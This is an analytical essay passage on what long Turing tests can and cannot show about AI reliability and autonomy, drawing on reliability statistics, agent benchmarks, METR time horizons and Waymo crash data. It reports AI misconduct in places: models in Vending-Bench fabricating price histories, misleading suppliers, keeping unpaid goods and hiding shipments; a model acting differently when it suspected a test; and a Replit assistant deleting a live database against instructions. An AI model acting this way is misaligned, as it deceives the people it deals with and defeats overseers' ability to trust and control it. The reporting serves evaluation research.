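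The builder could also train the model overnight on the day's conversation. The bet's rules don't require the computer to stay the same between sessions. If a test ran for several days, its committee would have to decide whether a model retrained overnight still counted as the same candidate.

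## What a passed interview says about reliability in mass use

Suppose a machine stays consistent about its invented brother for two hours, learns the judge's counter game and passes. Its developer then uses it to answer the public's questions about tax and medicines. The people who rely on it need to know how often it fails, and they can hardly learn that from a few good interviews. At a billion uses a day, even a failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean 100,000 failures daily.

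### Nine flawless interviews

In the shortest session the bet allows, the computer gives nine interviews. If it fails in a share p of all interviews, its chance of getting through nine without a failure is (1 − p)⁹, which is 5% when p is 28%. Nine interviews without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above 28%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A machine that fails in one interview out of ten would get through all nine 39% of the time.

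Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three: n trials without a failure rule out rates above about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Flawless interviews needed | Interview time at two hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 9 | 18 hours |
| 10% | 29 | 58 hours |
| 1% | 299 | about 600 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 6,000 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 60,000 hours |
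| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 6 million hours |

A judge who interviewed for 2,000 hours a year would need 30 years to show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. A single failure would raise the number of interviews needed from about 30,000 to about 47,000.

Counting questions instead of interviews gives a larger sample. At 80 questions per interview, the session contains 720, and if the machine answers all of them well, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about one in 240 questions. At a billion questions a day, that limit still allows about four million failures a day.

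A pass is weaker evidence than nine flawless interviews, because the bet lets the machine fail to convince one judge in each trial. The bet also compares the machine with people, who make mistakes too, so the machine can make errors and still win.

The calculation assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure, regardless of what happened in the others, that the trials are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the machine, and that somebody notices each failure. Interviews meet none of these conditions. For example, if the three judges in each trial ask much the same questions, the nine interviews provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones, and the failure rate could be as high as 63%.

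### What a determined judge adds

Judges in a long expert test choose questions that they think are likely to expose faults, so they can find a fault in far fewer questions than ordinary users would. Suppose ordinary users trigger some fault once in 10,000 messages, while a judge who knows where models break triggers it once in 200. Nine interviews totaling 720 questions would expose the fault 97% of the time, compared with 7% for 720 ordinary messages. If all nine interviews were clean, that would be good evidence that the machine doesn't have this fault.

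Nobody knows how much more often a judge triggers a given fault than a user does, and the figure must vary enormously from fault to fault. Judges may be hundreds of times better than users at finding questions that make a model drop its persona, but worse at finding errors in the fortieth line of an invoice, because hardly any judge will ask for an invoice.

Jones, Tong and colleagues make a similar point in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) about developers who deliberately search for bad behaviour in their models. These developers can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

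### One fault in every copy

If a thousand human clerks each have a 1% chance of misunderstanding a tax rule, about ten of them will get it wrong, and it is almost impossible that all of them will. If a thousand copies of one model replace the clerks, and the model has a 1% chance of misunderstanding the rule, the expected number of wrong copies is still ten, but probably either none or nearly all of them will be wrong.

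Copies of a model have the same parameters, so a question that tends to mislead one copy tends to mislead them all, even though their wording usually varies somewhat at random. If the model gets a tax rule wrong and no judge asks about it, the fault stays hidden until everyone affected by the rule gets the same bad advice. Human colleagues might catch one another's mistakes, but copies of the model may all approve the same wrong answer.

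One advantage of shared faults is that a developer who finds and corrects a misunderstanding can update every copy at once, while an employer has to retrain clerks one by one.

### Mistakes that sound human

A judge in a Turing test looks for signs that the candidate is a machine, but a serious mistake often doesn't show that. If a candidate confidently gives the wrong filing date for a tax return, the judge has little reason to suspect a machine, because plenty of people would make the same mistake. The judge may not know the right date either.

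How often a model makes such mistakes depends on how much it knows and on what it does when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose one model knows 90% of the answers and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, so it gives a wrong answer to 6% of all questions. Another knows only 60% of the answers, but it guesses wrongly on just 10% of the rest and otherwise admits that it doesn't know. It misleads its users slightly less often, on 4% of all questions.

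A Turing test hardly measures how often a machine guesses. Ignorance makes a candidate seem human, so a machine can improve its chances of passing by saying "no idea" about things it knows. The judge can't tell this from a real admission of ignorance, which is what people need in ordinary use when the machine doesn't know the answer.

Counting failures also leaves out how much each one costs. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks) are harmless, but some are catastrophic. Suppose one kind of failure happens once in 10,000 uses and costs $10, while another happens once in a million uses and costs $1 million. On average, the first costs a tenth of a cent per use and the second costs a dollar. A test of 30,000 uses would probably reveal the first kind but have only a 3% chance of revealing the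 second.

### Running the same task again

A judge usually asks a question once, whereas researchers who want to measure reliability set the same task many times. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service. A language model plays a customer who wants to return a purchase or change a flight. The agent must talk to this customer, follow the company's written policy and use software tools to look up or change records. At the end, a program checks whether the company's database is in the correct state.

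Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k separate attempts, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeded in c out of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With six successes in eight attempts and k = 4, 15 of the 70 possible groups contain only successes, so the estimate is 21%. The more familiar pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it is a better guide to what an agent can do at its best.

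In 2024, agents built on GPT-4o succeeded on less than half of the tasks, and their pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Pass^8 adds to the average because two agents that each succeed half the time can differ in consistency. If the first always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^8 is 50%. If the second has an even chance on every task, its pass^8 is about 0.4%. Users could learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but they would have to check everything the second one did.

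*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the test to Southeast Asian languages, measures this difference by dividing the chance of succeeding every time by the chance of succeeding once. With eight attempts, the first agent would score 1 and the second 0.008. *CAST* (2026) describes another version, in which the simulated customers have more varied personalities and the agent also handles telecoms and telehealth. A later version adds banking and speech.

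These tests are still much too small to establish very low failure rates, and their answer keys contain mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24. It ran each task five times in its standard form, for a total of 130 attempts. Even an agent that succeeded every time would have shown only that its failure rate was below about 2.3%.

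Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on these tasks and on 165 general assistant tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files. They examined whether an agent gives the same result each time, still works despite faults and rewording, can predict when it is likely to be wrong, and avoids serious harm when it fails. They concluded that two years of rapid progress in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability.

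That result is less bad than it sounds, because they deliberately measured reliability separately from accuracy. They score consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, but four successes out of five score only 0.36. A model that goes from always failing a task to usually succeeding therefore loses points for consistency. Newer models did fail less often, though, and they broke rules less often and gave better estimates of their own chances of being right.

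Many models coped well when their tools broke down but did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, which is more worrying for anyone relying on an interview. A judge who asks to "cancel my subscription" and gets a sensible reply still doesn't know how the model would respond to a customer who asks to "end my plan". Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violations in the customer-service tasks, and a judge would rarely take a wrong refund as a sign of a machine.

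An agent's unreliability matters more when nobody checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. They give the example of an AI assistant, made by the software company Replit, that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

### How reliability falls with length

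An agent may also be reliable on short jobs and unreliable on long ones. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that results on software and research tasks fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person. Under this model, an agent has a half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success.

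Under this model, an agent can reach 90% success only on tasks about a seventh as long as those it completes half the time. For 99% success, the tasks must be about 1/70 as long, and each additional nine shortens them by another factor of roughly ten. An agent that completes 24-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% on tasks of about 21 minutes and 99.9% on tasks of about two minutes.

Under the same model, the bet's nine flawless two-hour interviews are 18 hours without a failure, so by the rule of three the machine fails at most once every six hours or so. At that rate, we could count on 99% reliability only for conversations of up to about three and a half minutes.

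Ord has since given up the constant rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his newer conclusion that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Later analyses used a curve with one extra number, κ, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and smaller if it falls:

chance of success = exp(−(length/scale)^κ)

Estimates of κ for leading models run from 0.6 to 0.9. At these values the failure rate falls as a task goes on, so more of the failures come early, which makes agents less dependable on short tasks. The tasks an agent completes 99% of the time are about 1/110 as long as those it completes half the time if κ is 0.9, and less than 1/1,100 as long if κ is 0.6. The agent with a 24-hour half-life would then reach 99% only on tasks of between one and 13 minutes.

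*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the source of Ord's data, provides some independent support for this. It found that the length for 50% success is four to six times the length for 80%. A value of 0.75 implies a ratio of about four and a half, while a constant rate implies about three. The paper had too few tasks to measure lengths for success rates as high as 95%, so the figures for 99% are extrapolations.

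The failure rate may also only appear to fall during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that comparing different tasks can't distinguish a falling rate from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. If an agent fails some tasks quickly and others hardly ever, the tasks it hasn't failed after an hour will mostly be easy ones. An employer would want to know which explanation is right, because if it is the mixture, they could give the hard tasks to people.

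### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Jones and colleagues, who work mostly at Anthropic, offer a way to learn more from a small test. A model that answers a question safely once might give a dangerous answer if asked again, so they estimate each question's probability of producing the bad behaviour, even if that behaviour never appears in the test. Sometimes they do this by sampling many answers, but more often they use the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

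Most questions are very unlikely to cause trouble, and the danger comes from the worst few. The method uses the ten highest probabilities in the test to predict the highest probability among many more questions. Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in questions, the worst of 10,000 will have a chance of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60.

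The researchers tried this on attempts to get Claude models to give instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 questions to forecast the results for 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of tests, their forecasts of the risk from the worst question were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They found that the overall risk can be high even when no individual question is especially dangerous, because small chances add up over enough uses.

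A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the rule of three does far worse with the same number of questions. Organisers of a long expert test could apply the idea by keeping the judges' questions and having the machine answer each one several hundred times afterwards. This would show whether a flawless interview was typical or lucky. They would need a program that recognises bad answers, and would have to replay the conversation leading up to each question.

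The method assumes that test questions resemble the questions people will ask in use, and this assumption is a Turing test's weakest point. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test. Forecasting from 720 interview questions to a billion daily uses would mean going to more than a million times the size of the test.

### What 270 million miles have shown

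Driverless cars show how much evidence it takes to establish a low failure rate in practice. A human learner may get a licence after driving about 15 miles with an examiner. By the rule of three, 15 miles without a crash shows only that the learner crashes less than once every five miles.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to establish their rates of injury and death. People in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, driverless cars would need about 300 million miles without one to show that they are at least as safe. The larger figures apply when the cars are only a little safer than people, because distinguishing two similar rates takes many more crashes. Paddock told GlobalSpec at the time that no developer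 had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

Measuring how often common events happen takes fewer miles. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop read from the report's graph that a million miles would be enough to show that a car crashes no more often than a human driver. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle* (Thomas, 2016) added the condition that the car must face the same range of situations as human drivers, equally often.

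Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports the following crash rates, which include crashes regardless of fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

By these figures, Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes with injuries, including three serious ones, over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 1,020, including 58 serious ones. Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large. The evidence on deaths alone is still thin, because human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over that distance.

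Independent researchers have found a smaller but still large advantage for Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people over about 50 million miles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo crashed more often than people in only one of the four places studied, Austin, although the company's own figures show far fewer injury crashes there. An excellent average can therefore hide a poor result in one place or on one measure.

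Even this record covers only some kinds of driving. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars that produced its data travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into the same closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

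The cars run the same software, so any number of them can misread a construction zone in the same way, whereas three human drivers might all have entered the closure if the signs were bad. Waymo had already paused freeway rides and made corrections after similar incidents in May, but the corrections evidently didn't work. Nobody crashed or got hurt in the November incidents, so they wouldn't appear in the injury statistics.

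Waymo's software also keeps changing. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles. The same would be true of a language model that passed a Turing test in March if its developer had updated it by June.

### But people get jobs after an interview

Employers hire people after an hour's conversation, and governments license drivers after one short test. If that is reasonable, it may seem unfair to ask a machine for 30,000 flawless trials.

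The driving test works because an examiner already has a good idea of what people are like. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message from one of the engineers who reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem, explains that how much safe operation can prove depends heavily on how much confidence we could justify beforehand. With people, that confidence comes from long experience of other drivers and employees.

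Suppose experience shows that 95% of applicants for a job are careful and make a serious mistake once in 1,000 tasks, while 5% are careless and make one in every five. A careless applicant has a 13% chance of getting through nine tasks without a mistake, while a careful one almost always will. After nine good results, the chance that the applicant is careless falls from 5% to below 1%. The applicant is therefore probably in the careful group, but the rate of one mistake in 1,000 tasks comes from experience with other people, not from the test.

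A new kind of machine may not belong to either group. If it made a serious mistake once in 50 tasks, it would still get through nine tasks without one 83% of the time, so a pass would hardly count against that possibility. It may also make mistakes that no careful person would. A learner driver who handles junctions well almost certainly understands that a row of cones means a closed road, but Waymo's record on city streets didn't guarantee the same of its cars.

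People may also be steadier over long tasks. In the data Ord used, people succeeded at about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded at about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded at more than 20%. They might be better at correcting their own mistakes, or the average might combine strong and weak performers. If people correct their mistakes, an employer can be more confident that a good start will last. If they differ in ability, an employer can use a short test to screen out the weak ones, which isn't possible when every candidate is a copy of the same model.

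A bad hire also does limited damage. The new employee works at human speed, usually under supervision and often on probation, and the next hire won't share the same blind spots. A company that puts a model into a million conversations on its first day has none of these protections. It could add some by starting with a small share of users, having people check the work, and expanding only as the record improves.

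If dozens of models had passed the same long test and then had low failure rates in similar jobs, another model's pass would be much stronger evidence of reliability than the first pass was. Developers would have to publish those failure rates, and the new model would have to resemble the earlier ones closely enough for their record to apply.

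## Whether conversation can show that a system can act on its own

A machine that answered every question well might still be unable to do a typical job, because most jobs also require autonomy, the ability to act toward a goal over time without a person directing each step. A Turing test seems not to measure autonomy, because the judge supplies every prompt and the candidate's replies change nothing outside the conversation. The candidate's only goal is to seem human, and it has no budget to manage or damage to repair. Turing's rules also don't let the judge demand practical demonstrations, such as booking a village hall instead of explaining how to book one.

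In The Batch, Tanmay Gupta, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, makes a similar point about AI research in general. Gupta argues that economically useful work rarely ends with a single output. It takes a series of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Gupta also argues that many weaknesses of current systems don't show up in short tasks.

### Organising a fête by text

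A defender of the long test can reply that the judge can set a project. Suppose the judge asks each candidate to organise a village fête on £2,000, and plays everyone the candidate deals with. The candidate spends £600 on a marquee and £300 on a band, and promises the parish council an £800 fairground ride. An hour later the judge, writing as the marquee company, says it has gone bankrupt and can't refund the money. The candidate has £1,100 left. If it books another £600 marquee and still promises the ride, it has lost track of its budget.

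A typed conversation can include a goal, a budget and a setback, but the judge has to invent the rest of the world and keep track of it, which takes a lot of time. Running a shop for a simulated year might involve ten decisions a day. If the judge types 30 words to report the result of each, that comes to about 110,000 words, or 46 hours of typing at 40 words a minute. A program could do this work instead, but the bet bars judges from using computers for help.

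In a conversation, the candidate describes actions without carrying them out. It can say that it has phoned six marquee companies, and the judge makes up their replies. The candidate doesn't have to find their numbers, fill in a booking form or notice that a payment failed, and it faces only the problems that the judge thinks of.

Initiative is also hard to test in conversation, because the candidate can wait for the next message. Someone organising a real fête has to remember to chase the drinks licence on Thursday, even if nobody mentions it. A test lasting several days could check this by letting candidates send messages without being prompted, and asking them on Monday to send a reminder on Thursday morning.

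### Several days at work

In The Batch in January 2026, Andrew Ng described the Turing-AGI (artificial general intelligence) Test, in which the judge is still free to choose what to test but the candidate does real work. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, uses a computer with internet access, a web browser and software such as Zoom. The judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it in advance. In Ng's example, the candidate trains as a call-centre operator and then takes calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

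Ng compares the candidate to a remote worker whose computer has no webcam. The lack of a webcam hides the candidate's body, as typing does in Turing's game, though a call-centre worker presumably has to speak and listen in real time.

The work is secret because developers tend to tune their models, at least indirectly, to published test questions. Ng adds that any fixed set of questions covers only "one narrow sliver of intelligence". Supporters of the long expert test want unplanned questions for the same reasons.

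Ng drops the requirement that the machine pass as human, since he thinks useful work matters more than fooling judges. A machine that learns the call-centre script in five seconds doesn't have to pretend it took as long as a person would.

Ng's outline doesn't specify how many jobs a machine must do or whether the person grading the work knows who did it. The number of jobs matters because a machine that could do only half of all remote jobs would pass a one-job test half the time. To show with 95% confidence that it can do more than 90% of them, a machine would have to pass 29 randomly chosen jobs in a row. At three days each, that is 87 days of work for the machine and another 87 for the professionals. Copies of the machine could do all the jobs at once, but somebody would still have to design and grade the jobs.

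The test also covers only part of autonomy if the judge gives a lot of feedback, because a system that needs correcting after every step isn't working on its own. The judge could give less feedback each day and see whether the work stays as good.

### A Turing test for any pair of agents

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* sounds as if it might deal with action too. Mitropolsky and colleagues define the game their language models played for any two agents, A and B. B is the judge, and is equally likely to face another copy of itself or A imitating it. A passes if

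chance that the judge is right ≤ 1/2 + ε

where ε is a small allowance above guessing. If B is a person, this is roughly the two-party Turing test.

A pass means that A can do whatever B thinks to ask of it, but passes don't always give a consistent ranking of agents. Even if A can imitate B and B can imitate C, A may not be able to imitate C, because A has only had to satisfy B's questions and C may ask different ones. The researchers prove that A can imitate C under some fairly demanding conditions, but they don't claim that current models meet them. When a pass required that the judge do no better than guessing, the pattern held in just under 60% of cases in their experiments. They therefore gave each model an average score across its opponents, much like a chess rating.

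An agent can fail the test for a trivial reason. If every copy of B knows a secret password and asks for it, an imitator A that matches B in every other way will lose. A second version of the test fixes this by letting A question a copy of B beforehand. In a small experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed as Claude Opus 4.6 every time it could first ask a copy of Claude at least one question.

The main experiment had 2,160 games. GPT-5.4 was the best imitator, fooling its judges 91% of the time, but as a judge it was right only 55% of the time. It judged players to be imitators so often that it recognised another copy of itself in only 7 of 39 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge, at 81%.

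Longer conversations helped the strong judges. When Gemini imitated Claude, Claude judged correctly 40% of the time after one turn and 90% of the time after three or more. Extra turns did not help Ministral 8B, a much smaller model. The games lasted at most about ten rounds, so they don't show what hours of questioning would add. Claude also relied heavily on style. In the main experiment, it judged Gemini's imitations correctly in 22 of 40 games. When the researchers told it to ignore style and identity, it was correct in only 1 of 25, and when they also told it to ask difficult questions, it was correct in 5 of 25.

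The experiment does not test autonomy, because the nine models only chatted. The definition of an agent is broader, covering any program that exchanges messages in turn, and a message could in principle be a command to a computer. But because agents take turns, they never have to decide when to act.

| | Long expert test | Ng's test | Generalized test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tasks | The judge | The judge | The judge, a copy of B |
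| What the judge decides | Which candidate is human | Whether the work is as good as a professional's | Whether the candidate is another B |
| Standard of comparison | Human foils | A skilled human | B, which need not be human |
| Can the candidate act outside the conversation? | No | Yes | Not in the experiments |

### What a 27-hour time horizon means

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures autonomy more directly than conversation does. It times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to AI agents with tools. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, up from about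 an hour in March 2025. The doubling time it reports is about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 27-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work alone, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR times start without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer, so someone who already knew the project might finish a 27-hour task much sooner.

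The 50% success rate is an average over tasks, and the model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. If it has an even chance on each task in the third with mixed results, three attempts would solve 62.5% of all these tasks, compared with 87.5% if it had an even chance on every task. In both cases, someone has to be able to tell which attempt worked.

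A 50% threshold is also a poor measure of whether a system can work dependably. METR's task lengths at 50% success have been four to six times those at 80%. If that gap still holds, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to about four and a half to seven hours at 80%, and widespread use may require a success rate far above 80%.

By METR's definition, a long interview made up of unrelated questions is many short tasks. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could share the work, and a two-hour interview with 80 unrelated questions counts as 80 tasks of a minute and a half. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Extending an interview by days only adds more short tasks, unless the judge makes later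 questions depend on earlier work, as in the fête.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

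Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI systems can complete also aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

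### Work that no program can mark

Unlike most jobs, most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it scored their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Its November update therefore added tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

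METR (2026) had seen something similar in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. In a separate open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

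A conversation can expose poor judgment, one cause of failure in long projects, which supports the case for text-only tests. In an ordinary chat, a judge can ask a candidate to assess a philosophical argument or design an experiment, and an expert judge can grade the answer when a program can't. The judge needs expertise in the subject as well as in AI.

Some critics think that checkable tasks make models look far more autonomous than they are. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons based on benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google about real work inside those companies. At 80% success, Naam put the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

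The gap is probably real but hard to measure. Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from a general index of AI capability rather than using METR measurements. Employees may also ask for things that nobody could do, which would shorten the internal horizons, an objection Naam discusses. But even if the estimates were off by a factor of several, the horizons for real work would still be well below those for the benchmarks.

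### A simulated year and 77 real hours

Another way to test autonomy is to have a model run a business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate and restock, and its score is the money in its bank account at the end. Andon Labs uses the test to see whether models can stay coherent over such a long period.

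The best models now make a good profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average final balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Some of this involved cheating. Opus made up price histories and misled suppliers about what they had agreed, Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. If a judge had asked these models whether a shopkeeper should keep unpaid goods, they would probably have said no, but the simulation showed what they did when keeping the goods was profitable.

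But a model may behave differently if it realises that the business isn't real. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 suspected all year that it was being tested, and remembered details from the paper describing the simulation. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It was partly right, since the simulation does include dishonest suppliers and sudden refunds. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and it finished 12th. This doesn't show how much of the caution came from the suspicion. A judge who plays a bankrupt marquee company has the same problem, because both candidates know that the fête is imaginary.

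Andon Labs has since had models run real businesses, as described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The models had bank accounts, debit cards, web hosting, email and a browser, and could create other agents to help. They couldn't send unsolicited sales messages, and they had to deliver, within 24 hours, something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

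All 15 businesses lost money. The totals below come from the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service. A model that had done nothing would have beaten it, so the ranking is a poor measure of autonomy. The test also lasted only 77 hours, which is a very short time to make a new business profitable. No people worked under the same rules, so we can't tell how badly the models did. The results do show what a text-only test leaves out. One of Fable's businesses, which sold same-day funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503, though a judge might well have thought the idea sensible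 on paper.

### Doing a colleague's job

Office work is closer to what Ng has in mind. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

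This percentage is a different kind from METR's, because a model that meets two thirds of the requirements on every task may not have finished any of them, and a colleague has to find and fix what is missing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models in November, and none met the standard for an employee.

Another evaluation, ORGWorld, simulates nine-hour working days in which responsibilities change and the agent has to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the other 16 models completed less than 20%. Fable led this test but came 12th on the vending machine test, so skill at one kind of long task doesn't guarantee skill at another. At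 its ORGWorld rate, Fable would complete all five days of a working week about 16% of the time. That is low for a test like Ng's, though a skilled person might fail some days too.

### How far several days of text could go

A text-only test lasting several days could reveal a good deal about how well a candidate plans. The judge can see whether it keeps to a goal, updates its budget after a setback, asks for missing information, chooses sensible priorities and remembers to write on an agreed day. The judge also has time to see whether it improves with feedback.

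Failure at these things would count strongly against a machine's autonomy, unless the failure is only a slip in arithmetic or record-keeping. Someone who loses track of £2,000 in a chat may manage well with a spreadsheet, and so may a machine. The judge should therefore let both candidates keep notes, or at least not treat a slip in arithmetic as a failure to plan.

Success in conversation would be limited evidence that a machine can act on its own, because making a good plan is only part of the work. To find out whether the machine carries out its plan, the judge has to give it tools and inspect the resulting bookings, payments and files. This would also show whether it notices when an action fails and whether it can undo the damage. A simulated computer is enough for much of this and is safer than giving the machine access to a real bank account. The judge needs real customers and suppliers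 to find out how the machine copes with events nobody planned, or whether it treats people honestly when it has no reason to suspect a test.

If the organisers want to measure autonomy, they should let the machine work at full speed, even though its speed reveals that it is a machine, and have someone who doesn't know the timings grade the results.

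## Whether the test and general capability arrive together

People disagree about what artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, so forecasters need an event that everyone can recognise afterwards. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said "We've achieved AGI". Kahn (2026) observed in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that no one can agree on what that means. A machine passing the long test, by getting past a panel of judges after two hours, is a much clearer event. Passing is a good stand-in for AGI only if machines become generally capable at about the time they become able to pass.

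### One requirement among four

Metaculus has a heavily used question about the first "general AI system", with about 1,900 forecasters by mid-2026. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of the definition. A single unified system has to be able to:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can also send images and audio files
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people
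- average at least 90% on a large collection of exam questions from many fields
- solve programming problems of the kind employers set in interviews

According to Daniel Reeves, who runs several markets about AI on the play-money prediction site Manifold, the system must also get at least 90% of the programming problems right on the first try and score at least 75% in every exam subject.

This definition includes other tasks, evidently because the Turing test alone didn't seem sufficient. The model car needs its own test because nobody can assemble one by typing. The exams and the programming are less obvious additions, since a judge could set both in the chat. But a judge may not think to do so, and a machine could plead ignorance, which wouldn't help it pass a separate exam.

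The definition requires the system to pass the Turing test "reliably" but accepts a single demonstration as proof, so it is less strict about reliability than it looks.

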